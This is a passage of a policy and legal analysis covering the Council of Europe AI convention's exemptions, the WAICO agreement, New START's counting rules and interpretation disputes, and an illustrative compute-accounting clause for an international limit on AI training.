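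The EU's declaration is the hardest to interpret. It chooses the stricter option, but "through the implementation of" a single law, the 2024 AI Act, with other EU law as a possible supplement. If that legislation required less of companies than Chapters II to VI, the EU might argue that it had promised only what the legislation requires. The better reading is that the EU must still meet the standard in those chapters and will use the AI Act to do so. According to the report, the only reservation the convention permits is one for federal states, so a party cannot use a declaration to reduce an obligation it has accepted. A separate difficulty is that the declaration mentions marketing, making available and use but not design or retirement, although the convention covers a system's whole life.

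Parties may also amend their declarations "at any time", and nothing in the text prevents Norway from moving to the looser option after an election. The drafters expected approaches to develop, which suggests that they had movement toward the stricter option in mind. But that remark concerns only parties that started with the looser option, and an expectation in a report cannot add a rule to the treaty.

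### National security

Article 3 also provides that a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A separate paragraph excludes national defence altogether.

The convention exempts activities "related to" national security, which is a broad phrase. Suppose an intelligence agency and a public hospital network use the same AI model. The government might claim that everything about the model relates to national security, including the tests the developer ran for the hospitals. The text gives some reason to doubt this claim, because it exempts activities and not systems. The explanatory report confirms that the exemption applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security, and that a dual-use system stays within the convention when it is intended for other purposes. The convention also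 covers ordinary police work, even against threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. The exemption does extend to private contractors, because the report says it applies "regardless of the type of entities" involved.

Neither the convention nor its explanatory report states who decides what a national security interest is. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether to ban uses of AI that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, which leaves the judgment to that party. The national security exemption in Article 3 has no such words, a difference the explanatory report doesn't mention. Another party can therefore argue that a claim of national security is open to challenge, though it has no court in which to challenge it.

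The exemption comes "with the understanding that" the activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The phrase could be a condition, in which case a surveillance programme that violated human rights would lose the exemption and the whole convention would apply to it. It could also be a reminder of existing duties, so that the programme would breach other treaties but still fall outside this one.

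The report uses firmer language than the treaty. The drafters write that such activities "must" comply, and that any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. But they trace these requirements to other treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, and apply them only as far as those treaties do. They never suggest that a violation would bring an activity back under the AI convention. The report therefore supports the second reading, though its tone seems to favour the first. A government that quoted only the sentence about proportionality would misrepresent what the drafters had agreed.

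### Models that a company has not released

The research exemption matters more for frontier AI than either of these provisions. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

If a laboratory's staff used a new model for months before its release, a party could argue that the laboratory had already made it available to them. The laboratory's government would answer that "available" means available to outside users. The explanatory report slightly supports this reading, because its list of lifecycle stages puts making a system available in the same item as "supply". But the exemption covers only research and development, so it would not obviously protect a company that used the unreleased model to screen job applicants. The drafters also write that once a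 system becomes available, it should in principle comply with the convention "including in regard to" its design and development. If a company ignored the convention during research, its government could therefore have to review that research later.

### What the drafts add, and who was in the room

The explanatory report does not reprint earlier drafts or explain how the wording changed. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, had called for a treaty that would "be addressed to all stakeholders" and cover the whole life of AI systems. A draft the negotiating committee published in January 2023 still covered AI activities by both public and private actors. The final text kept the lifecycle coverage but gave each party a choice in how it addresses private companies.

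This history would rule out any claim that the convention imposes the same duties on companies everywhere, but the text of Article 3 already does so. The history helps less in determining what the weaker option requires, which the text leaves open. For that, an interpreter would want to know what the states that asked for the option said they would do under it.

Outsiders are unlikely to have heard those discussions. According to the report, 68 representatives of civil society and industry were observers in the committee, "participating in the negotiations together with States". But from early 2023 the states did the drafting in a group closed to these observers, reportedly at the request of the United States. The observers' notes would therefore be a poor guide to how the compromise came about. The report's introduction does not mention the closed group, which is a reason to be careful with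 the rest of its account.

### Who can settle a disagreement

Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties may make "specific recommendations" on its interpretation. The explanatory report describes these recommendations as a "joint expression of opinion" that is not legally binding but that parties should take into account in good faith.

That description may understate what the Conference could do. If every party supported a recommendation and meant it as the correct reading of the convention, it would be a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention and would outrank the explanatory report. A recommendation adopted by majority vote over an objection would carry much less weight. The convention doesn't specify how the parties will vote on recommendations. They must adopt rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force,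 so a single state could then insist on a veto.

The report and the treaty contradict each other on when the Conference can meet. Under Article 23, the Council's Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or most of the parties ask. The drafters write in the report that it "can only be convened" at the request of one of those two. Suppose the parties disagree about voluntary measures, but neither the Committee nor a majority of the parties asks for a meeting. The Secretary General could still call one under the treaty, but not under the report. The wording of Article 23 is clear and the result is reasonable, so the treaty prevails. The passage in the report is probably careless, and it shows why negotiators might hesitate to give a long commentary the same force as the treaty.

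Article 29 requires parties in a dispute to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. According to the report, they may also turn to the Conference by mutual consent, but only in a consultative role. No party can take another to court or arbitration under the convention. The parties could amend the text, but an amendment takes effect only when all of them have accepted it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

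China has sponsored an AI treaty whose founding members are mostly different from the signatories of the Council of Europe convention. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian news agency, lists all 29 signatories, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa.

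Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). One was Georgia, which has also signed the Council of Europe convention. By 9 November there were 38 founding members, and the Chinese foreign ministry said China had been the first to ratify (Yicai, 2026).

The agreement appears to be public, at least in Russian. Klerk (2026), a Russian business news site, reported that Russia's foreign ministry had published it and that China is the depositary, the government that keeps the original and receives notices of ratification. Klerk also reported that both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it took effect on 26 November. China had announced the first ratification less than three weeks earlier, so that date may apply only to the decree.

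Other official documents contain little about the terms. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress (2026) ratified the agreement in a single sentence, with no reservation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement is only a summary. Neither these documents nor the Russian reports mention which languages are authentic, how members would settle a dispute, or whether an explanatory report or other drafting record exists.

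An outsider therefore needs to see the language clause before relying on the wording of the Russian version. If only the Chinese text were authentic, the Russian would be a translation with no legal force. The summaries are even less reliable, because each is one government's description of what it signed.

The descriptions already differ on whether the organisation is limited to civilian AI. When Kazakhstan was preparing to sign, an official account carried by Mail.ru (2026) said the organisation's purpose included the safe development of AI "exclusively" for civilian purposes. The Chinese summary contains no such limit. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official urged members to counter the military use of AI, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Other members could rule that subject out if the agreement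 confines the organisation to civilian AI, but Iran can pursue it if the limit is only Kazakhstan's interpretation. The public text of the Council of Europe convention, by contrast, has an express paragraph on national defence.

National procedures may gradually fill the gap. Serbia signed the WAICO agreement, and its parliamentary documents on such treaties tend to be informative. When the government asked parliament to ratify the 2025 convention creating the International Organization for Mediation, signed in Hong Kong, the bill printed the English original beside a Serbian translation and named all six original languages. A similar bill for WAICO would give outsiders an original text and probably its language clause. Kazakhstan also put its document on a public consultation site until 15 July, the day before the signing. If the posting included the full agreement, anyone could compare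 that dated draft with the final version.

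## New START, and a compute clause redrafted by its methods

The Council of Europe's explanatory report is separate from the convention it explains, and its drafters claim no authority for it. The United States and Russia put much of their explanation of New START into the treaty itself (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on reducing strategic offensive arms, 2010). Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it was in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026. From February 2018, it limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads counted for them, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The treaty left the two governments almost no room to disagree about how to count a bomber, but they never agreed on what it meant for missile defence.

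### Rules that gave both sides the same number

Most of New START's detail is in a Protocol, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes in ten parts. Part One defines the treaty's terms, Part Six governs a joint commission, and Part Nine contains agreed statements. Article XIV makes the Protocol "an integral part" of the treaty, so an agreed statement had the same force as an article, and neither government had to argue that it counted as context for interpreting the treaty.

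The treaty does not define its most general term, "strategic offensive arms". The U.S. Department of State's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* (2010) explains that the negotiators instead listed the types of missile and bomber they wanted to limit, and defined those systems broadly enough to cover modernised replacements. Leaving the general term undefined was safer than leaving "nuclear explosion" undefined in the test ban, because New START's numerical limits did not depend on it.

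Many of the rules depend on events that the other side could observe or verify. A silo launcher starts to count when workers first install and close its door, and a missile when it first leaves the factory. If a crew takes a missile out of its launcher for maintenance, both become "non-deployed", and the government must report the change within five days.

New START counts "warheads" by its own rules, so the total can differ from the number of bombs. A missile counts as the number of reentry vehicles (the parts that carry weapons down through the atmosphere) mounted on it, whether nuclear or conventional. A deployed bomber counts as one warhead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

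Suppose a country has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles with four each, and 60 bombers that can each carry 16 nuclear weapons. These figures are invented, but the force exactly fills the limit of 700 missiles and bombers. Its warhead total depends on how the parties count the bombers:

| Method for bombers | Missile warheads | Bomber warheads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
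| Weapons on board on a normal day | 1,360 | 0 | 1,360 |
| New START's rule | 1,360 | 60 | 1,420 |
| Full capacity | 1,360 | 960 | 2,320 |

The force is legal under the first two methods and exceeds the limit by 770 under the third. The State Department explains that neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so the method used for missiles would have counted zero warheads per bomber. But a count of zero would have left out the weapons both countries stored at or near the air bases. The negotiators chose to count one warhead per bomber, partly because bombers are too slow to be well suited to a surprise attack.

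The rule measures military strength poorly, since it leaves out 900 of the weapons this force could use. Its advantage is that lawyers on both sides would get 1,420 from the same facts. The rule also encourages a country to rely more on bombers, though the limit of 700 restrains this because every extra bomber takes the place of a missile.

The two governments had tried other methods of counting warheads. Under the first START treaty, signed in 1991, they assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, even if a particular missile carried fewer. Under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, each country used its own method to decide which of its warheads counted. New START replaced this with one set of rules for both.

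The agreed statements dealt with cases that the main rules handled badly. For example, a missile may carry decoys or ballast that could look like warheads. In the Eighth Agreed Statement, the parties agreed not to count non-nuclear objects on a missile declared to carry at least one nuclear warhead. Inspectors could check the objects with radiation detectors.

### A commission that needed both sides

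Article XII created the Bilateral Consultative Commission, in which American and Russian delegations met to discuss how the treaty was working. The commission could change the Protocol without new ratification if the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010) lists agreements from 2012 on equipment for detecting tampering and on telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. In the commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2013), the delegations agreed to exchange telemetry on one launch each.

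These were useful decisions on questions where neither side had much to lose. The commission had no neutral member and no way to break a tie. Under Article V, a government that believed a new kind of strategic offensive arm was emerging could raise it with the commission, but the other government did not have to delay deployment while they talked. Article VIII, more unusually, required a government that thought its own actions might look ambiguous to take steps to prevent misunderstanding, such as giving information in advance.

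### Missile defence: one preamble, several readings

The parties recognise in the preamble that offensive and defensive arms are related, and that this relationship will grow more important as nuclear forces shrink. They add that "current" defensive arms do not undermine the effectiveness of either side's offensive forces. The only operative rule on missile defence, in Article V, bars each country from converting offensive missile launchers to hold interceptors, or interceptor launchers to hold offensive missiles.

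On 7 April 2010, the day before the signing, Russia and the United States each issued a statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* (2010) quotes both. Russia declared that the treaty could be viable only if the United States did not develop its missile defences "quantitatively or qualitatively", and that a build-up threatening Russia's nuclear forces would be a ground for withdrawal. The United States replied that its defences were not intended to affect the balance with Russia and that it would continue to improve them.

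Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said the preamble's language was "legally binding". The Obama administration agreed that the preamble was part of the formal text but denied that it limited missile defence. The American reading of the obligations is better, since the preamble describes the defences of 2010 and Article V contains a specific rule. But the word "current" implies that later defences might undermine the balance, which partly supports Russia's view of when it could leave the treaty.

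The Senate consented to New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed. The resolution, printed in the Congressional Record as *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), has fourteen conditions, three understandings and twelve declarations. Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments* describes conditions as directives that impose obligations on the president. One condition required the president to tell Russia that improvements to American missile defences would not justify withdrawal. The understandings had to go into the instrument of ratification, which the United States would hand to Russia. One stated that the preamble "does not impose a legal obligation on the Parties".

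Russia's lower house, the Duma, had postponed its final vote to study the Senate's text. Yuriev (2011), in *Kosachyov Sees START Ratification This Month*, quotes Konstantin Kosachyov, chairman of the Duma's international affairs committee, as saying that the Duma had written amendments "to balance" the Senate's work. According to BASIC (2011), a research organisation, the Duma approved the law on 25 January by 350 votes to 96, and Medvedev signed it three days later.

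Arms Control Wonk's *Russian New START Resolution* reproduces the State Department's translation of the bill at its second reading. In that version, the treaty's preamble has "indisputable significance" for understanding what the parties intended. The bill also repeats the passage on missile defence but omits the word "current", so an observation about 2010 becomes a premise that applies for as long as the treaty is in force.

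The documents had different legal effects:

| Document | Effect in international law | Effect at home |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Part of the treaty and its context, but creates no separate limit | None of its own |
| Statements of April 2010 | Evidence of each government's view | None |
| Senate conditions | Do not bind Russia | Bind the president |
| Senate understandings | Interpretative declarations, and context only if Russia accepted them | Fix the reading on which the Senate consented |
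| Russian ratification law | Evidence of Russia's view | Binds Russian officials |

Each government openly disagreed with the other's April statement, so neither statement could become context through acceptance under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention. The United States might have argued that Russia accepted the Senate's understandings by exchanging instruments of ratification after reading them. The Russian law makes that argument hard to believe, at least on missile defence. BASIC notes that the Russian parliament's statements were not part of the binding text either, and a state cannot ordinarily use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty.

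On a strict reading, the Senate and the Duma did not quite contradict each other, since a preamble can be important evidence of intention without imposing a duty. They disagreed more about new weapons. The Senate's third understanding was that future long-range non-nuclear weapons would not be "new kinds of strategic offensive arms" unless they met the treaty's existing definitions. The Russian bill said that before any new kind of long-range offensive weapon was deployed, the commission should decide whether the treaty applied to it. If the United States had been about to deploy a rocket-launched conventional glider, Russia could have asked it to wait for a decision, and the United States could have answered that none was needed because the glider did not meet the existing definitions.

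The disagreement over missile defence did little harm, partly because Article XIV let each country judge for itself whether "extraordinary events" justified withdrawal. Russia did not need its April statement to leave, and the American reply could not take away its right to do so. The Soviet Union had made a similar statement about the first START treaty, threatening to leave if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty. Russia stayed in START when the United States did so in 2002.

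New START ended when its term ran out. The two governments had extended it in 2021 for five years, the longest extension the text allowed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for another year. Reuters reported in February 2026 that President Trump had not formally responded and wanted a better deal that included China (*'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. In August Kommersant reported that Washington had declined to hold talks under current conditions.

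### A training limit with an account for each model

The draft agreement to halt superintelligence sets its training limits for each "run", which leaves open whether to count generated text and whether to add repeated runs together. The clause below would replace the first sentence of Article IV and settle both questions. It is this reference's own illustration, and neither MIRI nor any government has proposed it.

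> 1. No Party conducts or permits training that takes a model's account above 10^24 FLOP. The limit is 10^23 FLOP for a model that existed before this Agreement entered into force, or that the developer obtained after an unconnected developer had published it.
>
> 2. A model's account is the total of all counted FLOP since entry into force, across all runs, that contributed to its present parameters. A developer that starts from a model published by an unconnected developer opens a new account at zero. A developer that acquires a model in any other way takes over its account.
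>
> 3. Counted FLOP are all operations that update the model's parameters, or that generate, score or select data for its training. They count regardless of when they take place or whether the developer keeps the data.
>
> 4. If a developer trains on text that a model generated for another purpose, or on model-generated text from another source, each token adds 20 operations per active parameter of the model in training. Text that an unconnected person had already published adds nothing.
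>
> 5. For models subject to the 10^23 FLOP limit, operations leave the account after 24 months.
>
> 6. The developer reports to the Coalition Technical Body before an account first passes 10^22 FLOP, and continues only with the approval that this Article requires.

Paragraphs 3 and 4 copy New START's two ways of counting warheads. When a developer generates text for training, inspectors can examine its logs, so the clause counts the operations actually used, much as New START counted the warheads actually on a missile. When the text comes from a customer service chatbot or another company, nobody may know how much computing produced it, so the clause uses a fixed number, as New START did for bombers. That number, 20 operations per parameter for each token the developer used, assumes that a model wrote ten tokens for every one used, at two operations per parameter each.

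Under paragraph 2, operations count toward the same total if they contributed to the same final parameters, regardless of whether the developer planned the runs together. Two separate variants of one model each have their own total, but if the developer later merges them, the two totals are added together.

The clause also exempts a developer's own new models from the 10^23 FLOP limit, as Scher and colleagues intended. A developer may therefore pre-train a new model with 4×10^23 FLOP and post-train it with 2×10^23 FLOP.

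### An agreed statement with two calculations

The parties would adopt the following examples as an agreed statement in a protocol that, like New START's, is part of the agreement. The examples would decide any later case with the same relevant facts, even if a lawyer found another way to read the clause.

In the first example, a developer post-trains an older model with 10^11 active parameters. The model generates 5×10^11 tokens of attempted answers. A smaller grading model, with 10^10 active parameters, processes all of them, and the developer trains the older model on a quarter of them.

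| Step | Calculation | Counted FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 5×10^11 tokens × 10^11 parameters × 2 | 1.00×10^23 |
| Grading | 5×10^11 tokens × 10^10 parameters × 2 | 0.10×10^23 |
| Updating | 1.25×10^11 tokens × 10^11 parameters × 6 | 0.75×10^23 |
| Total | | 1.85×10^23 |

The run exceeds the limit of 10^23 FLOP. The total would be the same even if the developer had generated the text a month earlier or in another building.

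The second example concerns a developer that wants to train an older model several times, using 4×10^22 FLOP each time.

| Month | Account before the run | Account after the run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4×10^22 | Allowed |
| 8 | 4×10^22 | 8×10^22 | Allowed |
| 16 | 8×10^22 | 1.2×10^23 | Banned |
| 25 | 4×10^22 | 8×10^22 | Allowed |

By month 25 the first run is no longer in the developer's account, and the developer never carried out the run planned for month 16. If the developer published the model after month 8, an unconnected company could download it and start its own account at zero.

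### What goes into the record

Negotiators would decide at their first meeting what belongs in the official drafting record. It could include every draft circulated to all delegations, numbered and dated, and every written proposal, with the name of the state that made it. Whenever delegates removed or replaced a term in the training limit, they would adopt a short minute giving the reason. If they could not agree on a reason, the minute would record that, and no party could later treat the change as proof of a shared intention.

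Private notes and diplomatic cables would stay outside the record. A government could cite them only against the state that wrote them, so no party could use its own archive to escape an obligation. Delegates would also have to decide whether the published notes by Scher and colleagues belong in the record before a dispute depends on it.

The depositary would publish the record on the day of signature. It could withhold details such as the location of chips from the public, but it would give the complete record to every party, to any state considering joining, and to the legislatures that have to vote. Senator Mike Enzi, who voted against New START, complained that the administration had given senators only summaries of the negotiating record instead of showing all of them the full version.

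If the minutes will be public, delegates may make their real bargains in private, as the drafters of the Council of Europe convention did in their closed group. A rule about minutes can't prevent this, but a delegation that relies on a private assurance would know that it won't count later when the agreement is interpreted.

### Who decides, and what applies in the meantime

If two governments read the clause differently, either could ask the Executive Council for a joint interpretation. The council would have 30 days to adopt one by consensus. If it did not, the question would go to a panel of three. Each government would choose one member, and the chair would come from a list of neutral experts that the parties had agreed on when the treaty took effect. The panel would rule within 45 days, and the ruling would bind the parties until the council replaced it.

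A joint interpretation would apply only to training that starts after its publication, so ministers could not change a rule in the middle of a case, as they did under NAFTA. The panel could reject an interpretation that the words cannot support, and a change of that kind would need an amendment. The distinction between interpretation and amendment would matter a good deal in Washington. In 2010 the Senate required the president to consult leaders of its foreign relations committee at least 15 days before the New START commission considered certain proposals. It also insisted that any new limit on missile defence agreed there would need its consent. Senators would probably demand something similar for AI, and under the Biden Condition a president could not agree to a new reading alone. It would help if the Senate had approved the panel and its powers as part of the treaty.

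While a dispute is open, every party would follow the stricter reading, meaning the one that permits less training. This removes the advantage of delay for a government whose developers benefit from the looser reading, but it also creates an opportunity for abuse. A government could invent a dispute to hold up a rival's laboratory. Three restrictions would limit this:

- The government that raises the dispute must apply the stricter reading to its own developers from the same day.
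- The interim rule ends after 75 days, even if the panel has not ruled.
- Training that began before the dispute, under a reading the words could reasonably support, is not a breach.

Without the last restriction, a developer that had counted in good faith could expose its country to an attack, because the draft agreement presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. New START's Article VIII also suggests a duty for governments to report in advance any training they expect another party to question.

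### Exchanging understandings before anyone votes

The American and Russian legislatures each added their readings of New START after the negotiators had finished, and the Duma wrote its version in reply to the Senate's. Nobody had set aside a time when the governments could compare the two texts and reconcile them. A better sequence would be:

| Time after signature | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The depositary publishes the treaty and the drafting record |
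| By day 90 | Legislative committees hold hearings, and each government circulates every understanding that it or a committee proposes |
| By day 150 | Each signatory accepts or objects to the others' understandings in writing, and silence counts as acceptance |
| By day 180 | The signatories adopt the accepted understandings as agreed statements, then renegotiate or withdraw the rest |
| After day 180 | Legislatures vote on the same set of documents |

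Under the default rules of treaty law, silence does not count as acceptance of an interpretative declaration, so the signatories would have to agree that it does and apply that rule from the day they sign. New START is a precedent for applying parts of a treaty before it enters into force, since Part Eight of its Protocol provided for all the definitions to apply provisionally.

A legislature can make additions on the day of the vote, whatever the schedule. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 111-6* recommended New START with ten conditions, and the full Senate adopted fourteen. Governments could handle late additions by circulating each new understanding for another 30 days before exchanging instruments of ratification. If another signatory objected, the treaty would not take effect between the two governments until they had resolved the objection.

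This procedure might have prevented New START. If Russia had insisted before the vote that the preamble restrained American missile defences, the treaty could easily have lost the six votes it had to spare. Leaving the disagreement unresolved allowed the treaty to stay in force for fifteen years. Its limits applied for the last eight, although Russia suspended its participation before the end. The case for settling everything first is stronger for the compute clause, because a government that disagrees about a training limit might think a rival is building superintelligence, while one that disagrees about New START's preamble can withdraw.

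### How well the redraft would hold up

A precise rule shows developers where the limit is, and some will design their training around it. Paragraph 4 is an obvious target. If a developer keeps fewer than one token in ten, the fixed rate of 20 operations is lower than the number actually used, so the developer would gain by claiming that the text had another purpose. To check such a claim, inspectors would need records of what the model was being used for when it generated the text.

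A chain of companies is a more serious problem. One could add 10^23 FLOP of training to an old model and publish it, and the next could do the same. Ten companies could add 10^24 FLOP this way without breaking the limit. Companies with a common owner or a secret agreement would not be "unconnected", but much of what depended on the meaning of "run" in the original would then depend on the meaning of "unconnected". The protocol would have to define that word, probably by ownership, funding and contracts. A patient developer could also add about 5×10^23 FLOP over ten years by waiting for old operations to leave its account.

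A counting rule also doesn't detect anything. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, ten unmonitored groups of 16 H100 chips could together generate the text in the first example in about a week. An inspector who saw only the declared training facility would have to infer from the training data that the text came from elsewhere.

The numbers would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what a model can do at a given scale of training, so a limit that seems safe when states sign may not be five years later. Paragraph 3 should last longer than the fixed rate in paragraph 4, because it counts the operations a system actually performs and doesn't assume a particular design. The technical body could review both the limits and the fixed rate every year, though the United States or China could veto any change.

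A precise definition may also make some governments less willing to sign. In the first example, each token the developer trains on takes 14.8 operations per parameter if writing and grading count, compared with 6 for updating alone. Within a limit of 10^23 FLOP, the developer could train on about 60 percent fewer tokens. Its government would see this before signing and might refuse. As with the test ban, leaving the point vague could keep that government in the talks. But here the negotiators could raise the limit instead. A limit of about 2.5×10^23 FLOP would let this developer train on roughly as many tokens as the looser reading did, and both governments would know what they had conceded.

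The redraft settles two of the four disputes over the original draft, at least in part. It settles the one about generated text if developers keep honest logs, and the one about repeated runs for a single developer, but not for a chain of companies whose connections are hard to prove. An AI agent that improves by reading its own written notes would remain outside the training limits because its parameters do not change. A party could ask the council to consider the agent as a new method, much as New START allowed a party to raise a new kind of weapon, but no limit would apply until the council agreed on an amendment. The redraft does nothing about research that would "materially advance toward ASI", because that phrase has no quantity to count. Even if the parties agreed on a list of examples, they would disagree about some methods that resemble none of them.
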